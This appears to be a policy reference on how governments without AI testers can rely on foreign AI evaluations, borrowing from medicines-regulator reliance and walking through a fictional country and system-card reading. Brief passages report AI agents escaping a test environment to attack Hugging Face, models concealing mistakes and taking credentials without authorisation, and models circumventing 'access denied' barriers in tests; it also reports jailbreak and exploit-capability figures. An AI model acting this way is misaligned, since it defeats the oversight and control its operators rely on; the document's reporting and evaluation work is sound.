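# How states without AI testing capacity can use foreign AI evaluations

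## Who tests advanced AI, and what states without testers must decide

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) test their own products, and a few government bodies and outside research groups also run tests. Most of these testers work in rich countries. A typical government elsewhere has nobody on staff who could repeat the tests, but it still faces decisions that depend on the results. Its ministries buy chatbots, its regulators decide which products to allow, and its hospitals and power companies run software that a capable model might help someone break into.

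A relying state is one that bases a decision partly on an evaluation it did not run, and its reference evaluator is the body whose evaluation it uses. Reliance means giving significant weight to another body's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision. For example, if a ministry's chatbot runs on a model that a foreign institute tested in English, and the chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine in another language, the ministry is responsible for the error.

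### What an evaluation measures

A capability test measures how well a model performs tasks such as answering graduate-level science questions or finding flaws in software. A behaviour test (specialists say "propensity") measures how likely the model is to act in a certain way, for instance to hide a mistake from its user. In a safeguard test, a form of red-teaming, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to get the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government testers, makes roughly these distinctions.

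A recent chemistry test shows how the three differ. In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training and testing models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, many of them about knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and they got about half the questions right, with the best getting about 67%. These scores measure capability. Scale also found that models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous, which is a finding about behaviour. Neither result measures how much effort a determined user would need to get past a model's refusals, which testers can find out only by attacking the model.

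The same score can also be good news for one institution and bad news for another. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a ministry can use it to check its own code, but a hospital whose code nobody has checked should worry that attackers could use it too.

An evaluator first decides what the test is for and exactly what it will measure, then picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The evaluator then sets the prompt wording and the model's settings, runs the model, scores the answers and checks the records for faults. A simple program can score multiple-choice answers, but evaluators often use another AI model, called an automated judge, to score open-ended ones. NAAIMES advises checking a sample of the judge's scores against human scores.

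Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A tester who uses default settings may conclude that a model cannot do something it would do with a better prompt. Scores can also be too high because the questions were in the model's training data, so evaluators keep some questions secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason. Scale makes such tests, but the reason is sound.

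A further gap is that evaluators mostly test models rather than the systems that public bodies mostly buy. A benefits chatbot, for example, combines a model with instructions, a store of documents, filters and a screen or phone line. Testing such a system in the setting where people use it is called application testing, and the methods are less mature than those for testing models alone. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026, the network's members agreed that evaluators should test whole systems but left open how to do it.

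### Who runs the tests, and what the work takes

Developers test their models first and have full access to them. When they release a model, they publish a system card, a document that reports their tests and any that outsiders ran. They also have an interest in favorable results. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, noted that developers followed no standard approach to quality or consistency.

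After the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments began to set up AI institutes, which test advanced models or develop ways to test them. Britain's is probably the most capable. Such institutes can run tests that almost nobody else can, because the tests require national-security information that only authorised officials may see.

Independent evaluators are a more varied group. METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI agents can do, and RAND, a large policy research organisation, writes guidance on rigorous testing. University groups and commercial firms do much of the remaining work. Their independence varies. Masakhane, a pan-African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, partly using free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors also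 had ties to a model provider. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records these details for twelve African evaluation projects and distinguishes being free to publish from being able to run the test again the next year.

All of these testers need skilled staff, computing power, test material and access to the model. Any government will find it hard to hire skilled staff, because AI companies pay more. Even the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near the people it wanted to hire.

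Computing power is probably less of an obstacle than officials tend to assume, at least for modest tests. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of time on high-end AI chips for one of its speech-recognition studies. A study led from Barcelona, which used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Even so, African institutions did not design that study or conduct its analysis, and Adan and colleagues conclude that the sites lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. Neither project tested a frontier model, so both are at the low end of computing needs. But commercial frontier models run on the provider's hardware, and the tester pays for use. Data-centre counts, such as the roughly 260 for all of Africa in *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), are therefore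 a poor guide to who could run which tests.

Test material is scarce in most of the world's languages, so evaluators often translate English benchmarks, which reflect English speakers' assumptions about what counts as a problem.

Model access is the hardest to get, because developers decide who gets it. Anyone with an account has black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its internal workings. That is enough to check whether a chatbot gives wrong answers about pensions, but not to answer many deeper safety questions. Developers give far fewer people pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before release. None of the twelve African projects documents having had this access, so any findings came too late to affect a release.

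### The network, which approves nothing

Government AI testers have an international network. Ten countries and the European Union announced plans for it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and it began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, the only African member. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

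Its members also change their names, which can make their work harder to find. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The network's members work on how to test. Their February 2026 list calls for clear objectives, methods others can repeat, statements of uncertainty, headline findings that non-specialists can follow, and attention to languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first full guidance document, which builds on American draft guidance. None of this is a licence or a pass mark for any model. A government that wants to permit or forbid a product must do so under its own law. The EU's AI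 Office can demand information from developers and impose sanctions under EU law, but the network has no such powers.

The July guidance is also narrower than a relying state might hope. NAAIMES limits it to automated tests, mostly of capability, that use existing benchmarks. It does not yet cover tests of behaviour, safeguards or AI agents. It also does not yet cover how to interpret results, which is what a ministry without testers most needs help with. The members have said they will turn to agents next.

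They also serve national purposes. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US centre, stated in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network. That is no reason to distrust the centre's measurements, but it does mean that nobody in the network is responsible for looking after states outside it. Anyone can still read the network's guidance.

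### States with no institute, with a partial one, and with one still on paper

Of the 193 members of the United Nations, about 158 are not represented in the network, either directly or through the EU. A few of these, most obviously China, can test models anyway. Most have no institute, but their resources vary considerably. According to Cai and Guan, many small island states rely largely on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. Larger developing countries have universities, technology firms and regulators that could take on some of the work. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion in AI governance should mean being able to evaluate models and regulate procurement, more than being a signatory. That aim seems right, but it does not help officials who must sign a contract this year.

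Kenya has an AI institute and a seat on the network. According to Adan and colleagues, the institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. They also find no record of Kenya running a model in the network's three published joint exercises, although Kenyan staff wrote some of the test tasks. They distinguish design authority (control over what is tested, by what method, and what counts as harm) from infrastructure authority (control over the computing power, data, funds and model access that an evaluation needs). Kenya has gained some design authority but, as far as the documents show, no infrastructure authority. Canada's record looks similar in this respect, so national income cannot be the whole explanation, and published reports may omit work that an institute does privately. A state in Kenya's position can judge a foreign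 test with some expertise but may still have to take the results on trust.

India is a very large market with its own AI companies, but its institute remains unfinished. Accounts of the institute's status conflict. The government announced it in January 2025, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March 2026 as already at work. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) also reported in September that the government had established it.

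Recruitment notices and press reports, however, suggest that India's AI safety institute was still being set up. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026), an advertisement that closed on 2 June, lists finalising the institute's scope of work as a task for its future head. IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026), which closed on 21 September, is for a post supporting the institute's "establishment and build-out". On 7 October, Ayush's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, still spoke of the institute as yet to be formally constituted. In November, Mint's *AI governance* (2026) described efforts as "underway to operationalize" it, and officials told the broadcaster NDTV that a safety institute was being considered (*AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*).

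The people hiring for the institute are a more reliable source on its condition than a magazine. In late November 2026, India therefore appears to have had an announced institute, some staff posts and 13 funded research projects, but no working national tester. Rudra Chaudhuri, a policy analyst, wrote in the Hindustan Times in October that no Indian body exists solely to test the models that reach Indian users. He was arguing for the institute, but the official notices support his claim. The government's shared pool had passed 45,000 graphics processors by June 2026, according to Mint, so a lack of hardware does not explain the delay.

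### What these states have to decide

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports the French institute's advice that evaluators with little money start with the decision, asking who will make it and what result would change the next step. The advice is just as useful for people who only read evaluations. Four decisions come up repeatedly.

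| Decision | Evidence it needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a system for public use | How often the finished product gives wrong or harmful answers to the real users, on the real task, in their language; how well the underlying model's safeguards hold | The developer and foreign institutes for the model; the vendor, the buyer's own staff, local universities and native speakers for the product |
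| Permitting or restricting a product | Whether the model has dangerous capabilities; whether its safeguards survive attack; what harm local users are likely to suffer | Developers, institutes with pre-deployment access and independent evaluators for the model; local regulators, professional bodies and complaints records for the harm |
| Warning operators of critical services | What the newest models can do in finding and exploiting software flaws; who can get hold of them; which local systems are exposed | Foreign institutes, independent evaluators and developers for the models; the national cyber-security team and the operators for the exposure |
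| Responding to an incident | What happened; which model and version was involved; whether the fault persists; whether anyone in the country uses the product | The developer, the victims and outside investigators for the cause; operators' own records and the national cyber-security team for local effects |

Foreign evidence is most useful for warning operators. A model that can break into a common type of server can do so in any country, so a sound test in London is informative almost anywhere. Foreign evidence is least useful for purchasing decisions, which depend mostly on local factors.

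Governments without testers sometimes avoid the problem by adopting rules that require no testing. In November 2026 an Indian official told Business Standard, for its article *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. There may be good security reasons for this, but a rule about origin doesn't establish whether the domestic replacement works. The official said some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading ones, without naming a test that supported the claim.

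Deciding whether to permit a model is harder to settle by such a shortcut. Indian officials have discussed requiring "a vetting process" for the most capable models before release, according to NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*, and someone would have to do that vetting. According to the same report, restrictions in the United States on national-security grounds affected two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026, and access began to return in July. A regulator elsewhere deciding whether to impose similar restrictions would have needed to know what the Americans had found.

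States that can't test AI themselves have trouble finding out about incidents at all. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that developers around the world use to share models. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour, including models that concealed mistakes and acquired credentials without authorisation. Much of what a distant government can learn about such events comes from the company concerned. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but only between themselves. An international registry of significant security incidents is still only a proposal. About 400 scientists from 34 countries called in October for an international body that would keep one and eventually make it public (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*,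 2026, citing Reuters).

### Marenda, an invented country

Marenda is a fictional country whose situation many governments would recognise. Most of its four million people speak Marendan, a low-resource language, meaning one with little text and few tools for training and testing AI. Its digital ministry has three technical staff, none of whom has ever run an AI evaluation. The country has no AI institute, no seat in the network and no agreement with any developer.

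A vendor has offered the ministry a chatbot that would answer questions in Marendan about welfare benefits and basic health. It runs on a foreign frontier model. The developer has published a system card for the model, and a foreign institute has published results from some tests, nearly all of which were in English. The minister would like the service running within the year, because people in rural districts now travel half a day to ask whether they qualify for a child allowance. A family could miss out on the allowance because of a wrong answer, and a wrong answer about a fever could do more serious harm.

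The ministry also worries about cyberattacks. It runs the benefit payment system and hosts hospital records, both on ageing software, and its staff have read that new AI models can find and exploit flaws with little human help. They want to know whether the threat to their systems has risen, and whether to tell the hospitals to spend money on protection now.

The three staff can do little original testing on the cyber question, but they may not need to. Foreign evaluators have measured the relevant skill, and the ministry can tell from its own records which software is out of date. The chatbot is different because the foreign institute has not tested that product or done any testing in Marendan. The staff can test it themselves by typing in questions, as any customer could, and finding nurses and benefits clerks who speak Marendan to read the answers.

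## How medicines regulators rely on one another, and what carries over to AI

Medicines regulators have faced a version of Marenda's problem for decades. A company that wants to sell a new drug submits thousands of pages of laboratory and clinical data, and a small country's regulator may have only a few people able to read them. Many regulators therefore use one another's work. In 1969 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a certification scheme that gives importing countries some assurance about the quality of foreign medicines, and since 1995 EU countries have had a procedure for recognising one another's drug approvals.

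WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) gives general guidance on such arrangements. Under its definition of reliance, a regulator that uses another's assessment stays accountable for its own decision. So if a drug it approved this way injures people, it can't excuse itself by saying that a foreign agency approved the drug first.

### Relying a lot or a little

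At one extreme, a regulator reviews all the data itself. In work-sharing, several regulators reduce their workload by dividing up the manufacturing, laboratory and clinical data from the same application. They compare findings, and each makes its own decision. In an abridged review, the regulator starts from a foreign assessment report and examines only some of the data behind it. A regulator can do even less, confirming only that the foreign findings apply in its own country, or only that the product submitted to it is the one the foreign regulator assessed. WHO calls this last check verifying "sameness" and says regulators should do it in every form of reliance.

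Recognition is the fullest form of reliance. The regulator accepts a foreign decision as its own and does no further assessment, usually under a binding law or treaty. Mexico unilaterally recognises approvals from certain foreign regulators. Mutual recognition takes much longer to arrange, because each side must first establish that the other's system is equivalent to its own.

A WHO survey found that reliance was widely practised, especially among well-resourced regulators, which should reassure officials who fear that relying on others looks weak. But a well-resourced regulator has people who can read a foreign report and notice what is missing from it, and a ministry with three technical staff may not. WHO says that reliance does not remove the need for a capable local regulator, and it expects senior staff to work out what foreign findings mean locally.

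The most recent practical guide, the *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), describes how regulators now run reliance schemes. It comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of authorities that regulate products such as implants, scanners and diagnostic tests. In Singapore, a company can get an abridged review if one of the regulator's chosen reference authorities has already approved its device for essentially the same use. The company submits proof of the approval and a summary of the technical file, and the Singaporean regulator can ask for more before it decides. Australia's regulator may recognise decisions by foreign regulators named in law, but it still audits some applications.

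Two pieces of IMDRF's advice suit a poor country particularly well. A regulator should first check whether public information is enough for its decision, because agreements to share confidential reports take a long time to negotiate and the foreign regulator may not want one. A regulator should also keep the power to change or end the scheme.

### How regulators choose whom to rely on

For years, the usual approach was to rely on a "stringent regulatory authority". International buyers of medicines were using the idea by 2003, and the Global Fund, which pays for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, published the first definition in 2008. The definition was based on membership of the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree technical requirements. In 2017 a WHO committee adopted an interim version that covered only regulators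 that had been members, observers or treaty partners of members before 23 October 2015, so other regulators could not qualify even if they improved.

WHO has since replaced the label with a list of WHO-Listed Authorities, which have to show that they do the work well. *Evaluating and publicly designating regulatory authorities as WHO-listed authorities* (WHO, 2021), a policy WHO has since revised, sets out the process. A country asks for its regulator to be considered. WHO then scores the regulatory system on a four-level scale. The regulator needs at least level 3 overall and must meet the level 4 indicators for the activities it wants its listing to cover. Evaluators then examine its output to see whether it consistently follows international standards. An advisory committee makes a recommendation, and WHO publishes the listing with its scope and the evidence reviewed. The first listing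 lasts five years, and WHO can remove a regulator from the list and publish the reasons.

WHO lists regulators for particular products and functions, so nobody has to decide whether a regulator is good in general. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs* carried over regulators with older labels until WHO could evaluate them. It included India's and Indonesia's regulators for vaccines only, and Ghana's and Nigeria's for medicines only. Germany had one agency on the list for medicines and another for vaccines.

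This process takes years. Indonesia's regulator reached level 3 for vaccines in 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *BPOM’s global recognition* (2026), a celebratory opinion piece. WHO (2025) announced Indonesia's and Australia's listings in December 2025. These brought the total to 41 authorities from 39 countries, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia and Indonesia achieve WHO Listed Authority status in medical products regulation* (2025). They also completed the move of every formerly "stringent" regulator to the new system, according to Batam News Asia's *Australia and Indonesia gain WHO's highest regulatory recognition* (2026). This was about eight years after the interim definition.

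For medical devices, the change has barely begun. In July 2026 WHO (2026) published a temporary list of 12 device regulators, including those of Brazil, China, Russia and the United States. It drew the names from regulators it already recognised and from members of IMDRF's management committee, so for now a regulator can again qualify through membership.

### One drug approval, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell a malaria tablet in a small country. The tablet is "prequalified", meaning that WHO has assessed it, and the country takes part in WHO's collaborative registration procedure for prequalified medicines.

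The company applies to the national regulator and confirms that the tablet is the same one WHO assessed. The regulator checks the ingredients, strength, form, intended use, manufacturing process and suppliers of the active ingredient. The company must also report anything it has learned about the tablet since WHO assessed it.

If the company consents, WHO then sends the regulator its unredacted reports on the tablet and the factory. The regulator can see in them where the assessors had doubts, whereas a published summary may state only that the evidence was satisfactory.

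The regulator now has time for questions that WHO could not answer for it: whether the tablets will survive the country's heat and humidity, whether local patients often have another disease or take another medicine that changes the balance of benefit and risk, and whether the label is right for the people who will read it. If there is too little evidence on one of these points, it asks the company for more.

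WHO expects the regulator to decide within 90 calendar days, and the regulator can refuse the product. After approval, WHO tells the regulator when the product changes, and the regulator monitors side effects in its own country. More than 100 countries pool reports of side effects in a database called VigiBase, so a small country can check whether others have seen the same reaction.

### What reliance has achieved so far

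The evidence on speed is encouraging but thin. In an update from around the end of 2025, WHO reported that countries had registered 38 products through the procedure for diagnostic tests, in 71 days on average. That is within the 90-day target, but to tell how much time reliance saved, one would need to know how long the same regulators take to register similar products without WHO's help. The sample is also favourable, because every product had already passed one demanding assessment.

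There is less evidence on whether regulators make better decisions when they rely on others. WHO's 2021 guidance argues that they can and asks regulators to measure the effects, but it gives no figures for safety or mistakes. The argument is reasonable, because a regulator that doesn't repeat laboratory work has more time to monitor side effects and look for fake medicines. But if the reference authority misses a problem, every regulator that relied on it may miss it too. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment where possible. A regulator that ignores this may count three approvals as three independent opinions when two of them relied on the first.

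Uptake has been slow. The procedure for diagnostic tests had 41 participating authorities at the time of the update, or about one for every five countries. WHO estimated in 2025 that two in three national regulators still lacked a stable, well-functioning system. Its guidance lists obstacles including weak political support, translation costs, reports with too little detail and staff who distrust foreign work. The obstacle most relevant to AI is lack of access to the reference authority's complete assessment. Regulators also have to spend money on training, new procedures and sometimes new laws before reliance saves them any.

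Small regulators also depend on the central body continuing to operate. WHO's 2025 report on regulation and prequalification describes a year in which disruptive decisions strained funding, planning and partners' commitment. Even so, prequalification has continued to grow. In September 2026, WHO extended it to more kinds of medical device, including new technologies for tuberculosis screening (WHO, 2026).

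### What AI lacks

The most obvious difference is that in most countries nobody approves a general-purpose AI model before its release, so other states have no decision to recognise. They can still practise reliance, because WHO's definition of it also covers assessments and other authoritative information, which surely includes a good foreign evaluation.

A state that relies on a foreign drug approval gets a judgment that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. A foreign AI evaluation usually provides only a measurement, so the relying state has to make that judgment itself. If a model answers 90% of medical questions correctly, for example, the ministry still has to decide whether that is good enough for parents with sick children.

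Officials also should not treat a lack of foreign restrictions as approval. IMDRF gives the example of a regulator that wants to recognise a neighbour's decisions but finds that the neighbour exempts low-risk devices from registration. The regulator leaves those devices out of the scheme because the neighbour never assessed them. Regulators have not assessed most AI products either.

Legislators could close this gap by requiring approval for some models, though whether they should is a separate question. Without such a law, a government has less leverage over an AI developer than over a drug company, because the developer can often serve the country's residents over the internet without permission. A drug company needs permission to sell its medicines, so it hands over its files. A ministry has the most leverage over a developer when it is a customer and has not yet signed the contract.

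Nobody publishes a list of competent AI evaluators comparable to WHO's. Using membership of the international network instead would repeat the mistake behind the "stringent" label, because members did not have to pass a performance test like WHO's to join. Kenya is a member, but the public record doesn't show its institute running a model in the joint exercises. A proper list is possible in principle, but WHO had agreed standards and a scoring tool before it listed anyone, and the network finished its first full guidance only in July 2026. An official with a contract to sign this year should publish their own list of reference authorities and the reasons for choosing them, as WHO advises medicines regulators to do anyway. They should also list authorities by function, as WHO does, because an institute may be excellent at cyber testing and have nothing useful to offer on health advice in Marendan.

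Full reports are also hard to get. A relying state usually has only a system card and perhaps a public summary from an institute. Developers and institutes could, and probably should, share more under confidentiality agreements, as WHO and drug companies do. Some material would stay secret even then, for a reason that rarely arises in drug assessment. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards is useful to defenders, but attackers could also use it as instructions.

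A few AI products avoid these difficulties because they count as medical devices. IMDRF's definition of a medical device includes software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. If a hospital wants to buy a program that reads chest X-rays, a foreign device regulator may well have approved it already, and the hospital's government can use its ordinary process for medical devices. The government should check for such an approval before it creates a new process.

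### The sameness problem

Two batches of a tablet from the same factory should have the same contents, and a laboratory can check that they do. Brazil's regulator requires a device to be "essentially identical" to the approved one in composition, manufacturing process, intended use and study results. Few AI products would meet that standard, because they could differ in any of these respects.

The first is the model, which developers sometimes update without changing the name customers know it by. The same version can also perform differently with different settings. If the evaluator let the model work on each problem for an hour and the ministry pays for ten seconds, the model will not match its published results when the ministry uses it.

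Safeguards can differ too. An institute may switch off a developer's filters to see what the model can do without them, or leave them on to see whether they work. A vendor may sell access with different filters, or with none. A state can't apply either result to the vendor's product unless the vendor can say which safeguards it uses.

A fault in the surrounding software, whether in the instructions, the store of benefit rules or a translation step, can also produce a wrong answer from a good model. Finally, the use may differ from the one evaluated. Helping an English-speaking doctor check a diagnosis is a different task from answering a parent who asks in Marendan about a fever.

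Sameness is harder to check in AI models than in tablets. A ministry with black-box access can't inspect the model, but it can ask the same set of questions each month. A large shift in the answers would suggest that something has changed. Small shifts prove little, because many models give slightly different answers to the same question. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to check. A technician can compare a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file with the published one and, if the two match, be practically certain that the files are identical. This is a better test of sameness than any available for tablets, but it covers only the model.

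Contracts can close part of the gap. A buyer can insist on the exact version name, a list of safeguards and advance notice of changes, and can ask the vendor to keep the version fixed. But developers retire old versions, often within a year or two, so fixing the version only delays the problem. Contracts also can't change the pace of AI development, which is a problem for the method as a whole. A 90-day review, quick for a medicine that doctors will prescribe for 20 years, is slow for a model that its developer may replace next quarter.

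How much has to match depends on the decision a government is making. A government buying a chatbot needs all four things to match, or its own evidence on any that don't. If it is warning hospitals about cyberattacks, it needs to know only that attackers can get a model as capable as the one the evaluators tested.

Even if the product tested abroad were identical to the one used locally, local questions would remain, and these are larger for AI than for medicines. Human bodies are similar enough that a drug trial in Brazil is good evidence in Ghana, with some allowance for differences in climate and other diseases. A model's accuracy in English is much weaker evidence of its accuracy in a language with little text in its training data. Better training data may narrow that difference, but measuring it requires a test in that language.

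### A reliance procedure for AI

WHO and IMDRF wrote their guidance for medical products, and neither proposes extending it to AI evaluations in general. Others may have proposed this, since the analogy is natural. The procedure below is this reference's own adaptation of their guidance, and no government has tried it.

1. Write down the decision, the official who will sign it, and what finding would change it. If the product is legally a medical device, use the device route.
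2. Name the evaluators whose work you will use, and for what. Give a reason for each. "It is a member of the network" is not enough.
3. Ask the vendor to state in writing which model version, settings and safeguards it uses and what software it has added. Compare these, and the intended use, with what the evaluator tested. Mark each as same, different or unknown, and treat unknown as different.
4. Get the fullest version of each report. Start with what is public, then ask the vendor and developer, and approach the foreign institute only if something important is still missing. Read the original rather than a news story or another government's summary of it.
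5. Go through the findings one at a time. Accept a finding if it concerns something that matches your case, accept it with a stated limit if the match is partial, and otherwise set it aside.
6. List the questions that remain. Test those that local staff can test, and say plainly which ones nobody has answered.
7. Decide. The choices include a small trial, a narrower use and a refusal. If an unanswered question could involve serious harm, choose one of these over a full launch.
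8. Publish the decision and say that it relied on foreign evidence, leaving out anything confidential.
9. Set an expiry date, and name the events that would reopen the decision sooner, such as a new model version.

The fifth step needs the most skill, and a small team will sometimes get it wrong, but a written record lets somebody else find the mistake. The whole exercise should fit on a page, because busy officials will not keep up anything longer. A few lines would be enough for a low-stakes purchase, such as a tool that drafts internal memos.

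Here is how Marenda's digital ministry might fill in the page for its chatbot. The details are invented, like the country.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to let the public use the vendor's chatbot, in Marendan, for questions about welfare benefits and basic health |
| Who signs | The head of the digital ministry, after advice from the health ministry |
| Foreign evidence used | The developer's system card; the foreign institute's published test results |
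| Why these sources | The institute explains its methods and does not sell the model. The developer has an interest in good results but is the only source on some safeguards |
| Model | Same, according to the vendor's written statement. The ministry cannot verify this |
| Safeguards | Unknown. The vendor has not said whether it changed the developer's filters. Treated as different |
| Surrounding software | Different. The vendor added instructions, a store of benefit rules and a translation step, and no outsider has tested them |
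| Use | Different. Nearly all the foreign tests were in English, and none involved Marendan benefit rules |
| Findings accepted | The model can follow written rules and answer questions about them in English |
| Accepted with a limit | The model usually refuses dangerous requests. Shown in English only, with the developer's own filters |
| Findings set aside | High scores on English medical questions |
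| Questions still open | How often does it wrongly tell a family that it does not qualify for the child allowance? Does it send a parent to a clinic when a fever is dangerous? Do its refusals hold in Marendan? |
| Decision | No public launch yet. Benefits clerks will try the chatbot on past cases with names removed. Nurses will check the health answers separately, and the health function stays off for everyone else |
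| Conditions for the vendor | Disclose the safeguards before the trial starts; give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, filters or instructions |
| Expiry | Six months from signature, or sooner if the model changes or a clerk or nurse reports a seriously harmful answer |
| Publication | On the ministry's website, in Marendan, with a note that the decision relied partly on foreign tests |

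The warning to hospitals about cyberattacks needs a separate, much shorter record, because the ministry isn't buying anything and the vendor's filters and software don't matter. The staff should send the warning without waiting for the chatbot trial to finish.

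## Reading a developer's system card

For a government that can't test models, the developer's system card is usually the first evidence available, and sometimes the only evidence. It is free and public, and it normally comes out with the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, on 3 September, the day it began to release Astra, its most capable model. An outside evaluator's own report may come weeks later or not at all.

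System cards are long, though, and Astra's has more than 80 charts. Marenda's three technical staff could not check most of it, but they could work out which parts matter for their decisions and which they would be taking on trust.

### What a card contains

System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic contain similar material, including capability tests, often with human experts' scores for comparison. For example, on 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology, Astra got about 56% completely right, while an expert at the 80th percentile gets about 31%.

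The developer compares such results with its risk thresholds, the levels of capability at which its own policy calls for extra precautions. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses CB-1, which covers making known kinds of weapon, and CB-2, which covers making novel ones.

Cards also report safeguard tests, which often use jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). In one of OpenAI's behaviour tests, the model runs into an "access denied" message or a similar barrier during an office task. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

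### A reading procedure

1. Find the exact model that the developer tested, and the safeguards that were on during each test. Compare both with what the vendor is selling.
2. Find each risk threshold, who set it, and who decided whether the model had crossed it.
3. Mark each main claim as a measured result or a judgement.
4. Check how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability, including how much time and which tools they gave the model.
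5. See which outsiders tested the model, for how long and with what access, and whether they could publish without the developer's permission.
6. List what nobody tested, starting with your own language and your own use.

It helps to save a dated copy of a system card before reading it, because developers edit cards after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test, so a ministry choosing a health chatbot in the card's first 19 days would have used the wrong numbers. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows mostly trivial corrections, such as changing a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. But Anthropic also changed a statement about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", explaining that this was the wording of its original commitment. A ministry relying on that commitment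 would want to know which models it covered.

### Which model, and with which safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, is useful to read alongside Astra's. Anthropic has since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but it still recommends that users start with Opus 5.5 for most tasks, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (2026). A ministry is therefore quite likely to find Opus 5.5 in a vendor's offer.

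A product name may not be enough to identify the model. A vendor who promises "GPT-6" could mean GPT-6 Astra or either of two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI's card covers in an appendix. When OpenAI attacked all three with jailbreaks aimed at the most dangerous biological information, Astra refused 98% of the time, Sol 81% and Luna 73%.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The newer pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about biology or cybersecurity, an older Opus model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So some of a customer's answers may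 come from a model whose system card the customer hasn't read.

Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI ran those jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in its products, so the products should do better. OpenAI also asked Astra to write code showing that a software flaw could be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the usual safeguards and 92% with the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives to approved security specialists.

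Which safeguards apply can also depend on how the vendor connects to the model. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions in most of its products, but not through the Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. This gap probably matters little for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it would matter more if the vendor later connected the chatbot to the payment system. The vendor should be able to say in one line which interface it uses.

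### Thresholds and judgements

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote this definition, ran most of the tests, and decided both that Astra met the definition and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

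In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. When experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests used different targets, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they show that calling Astra "Critical" depends on what counts as hardened and how many systems count as "many".

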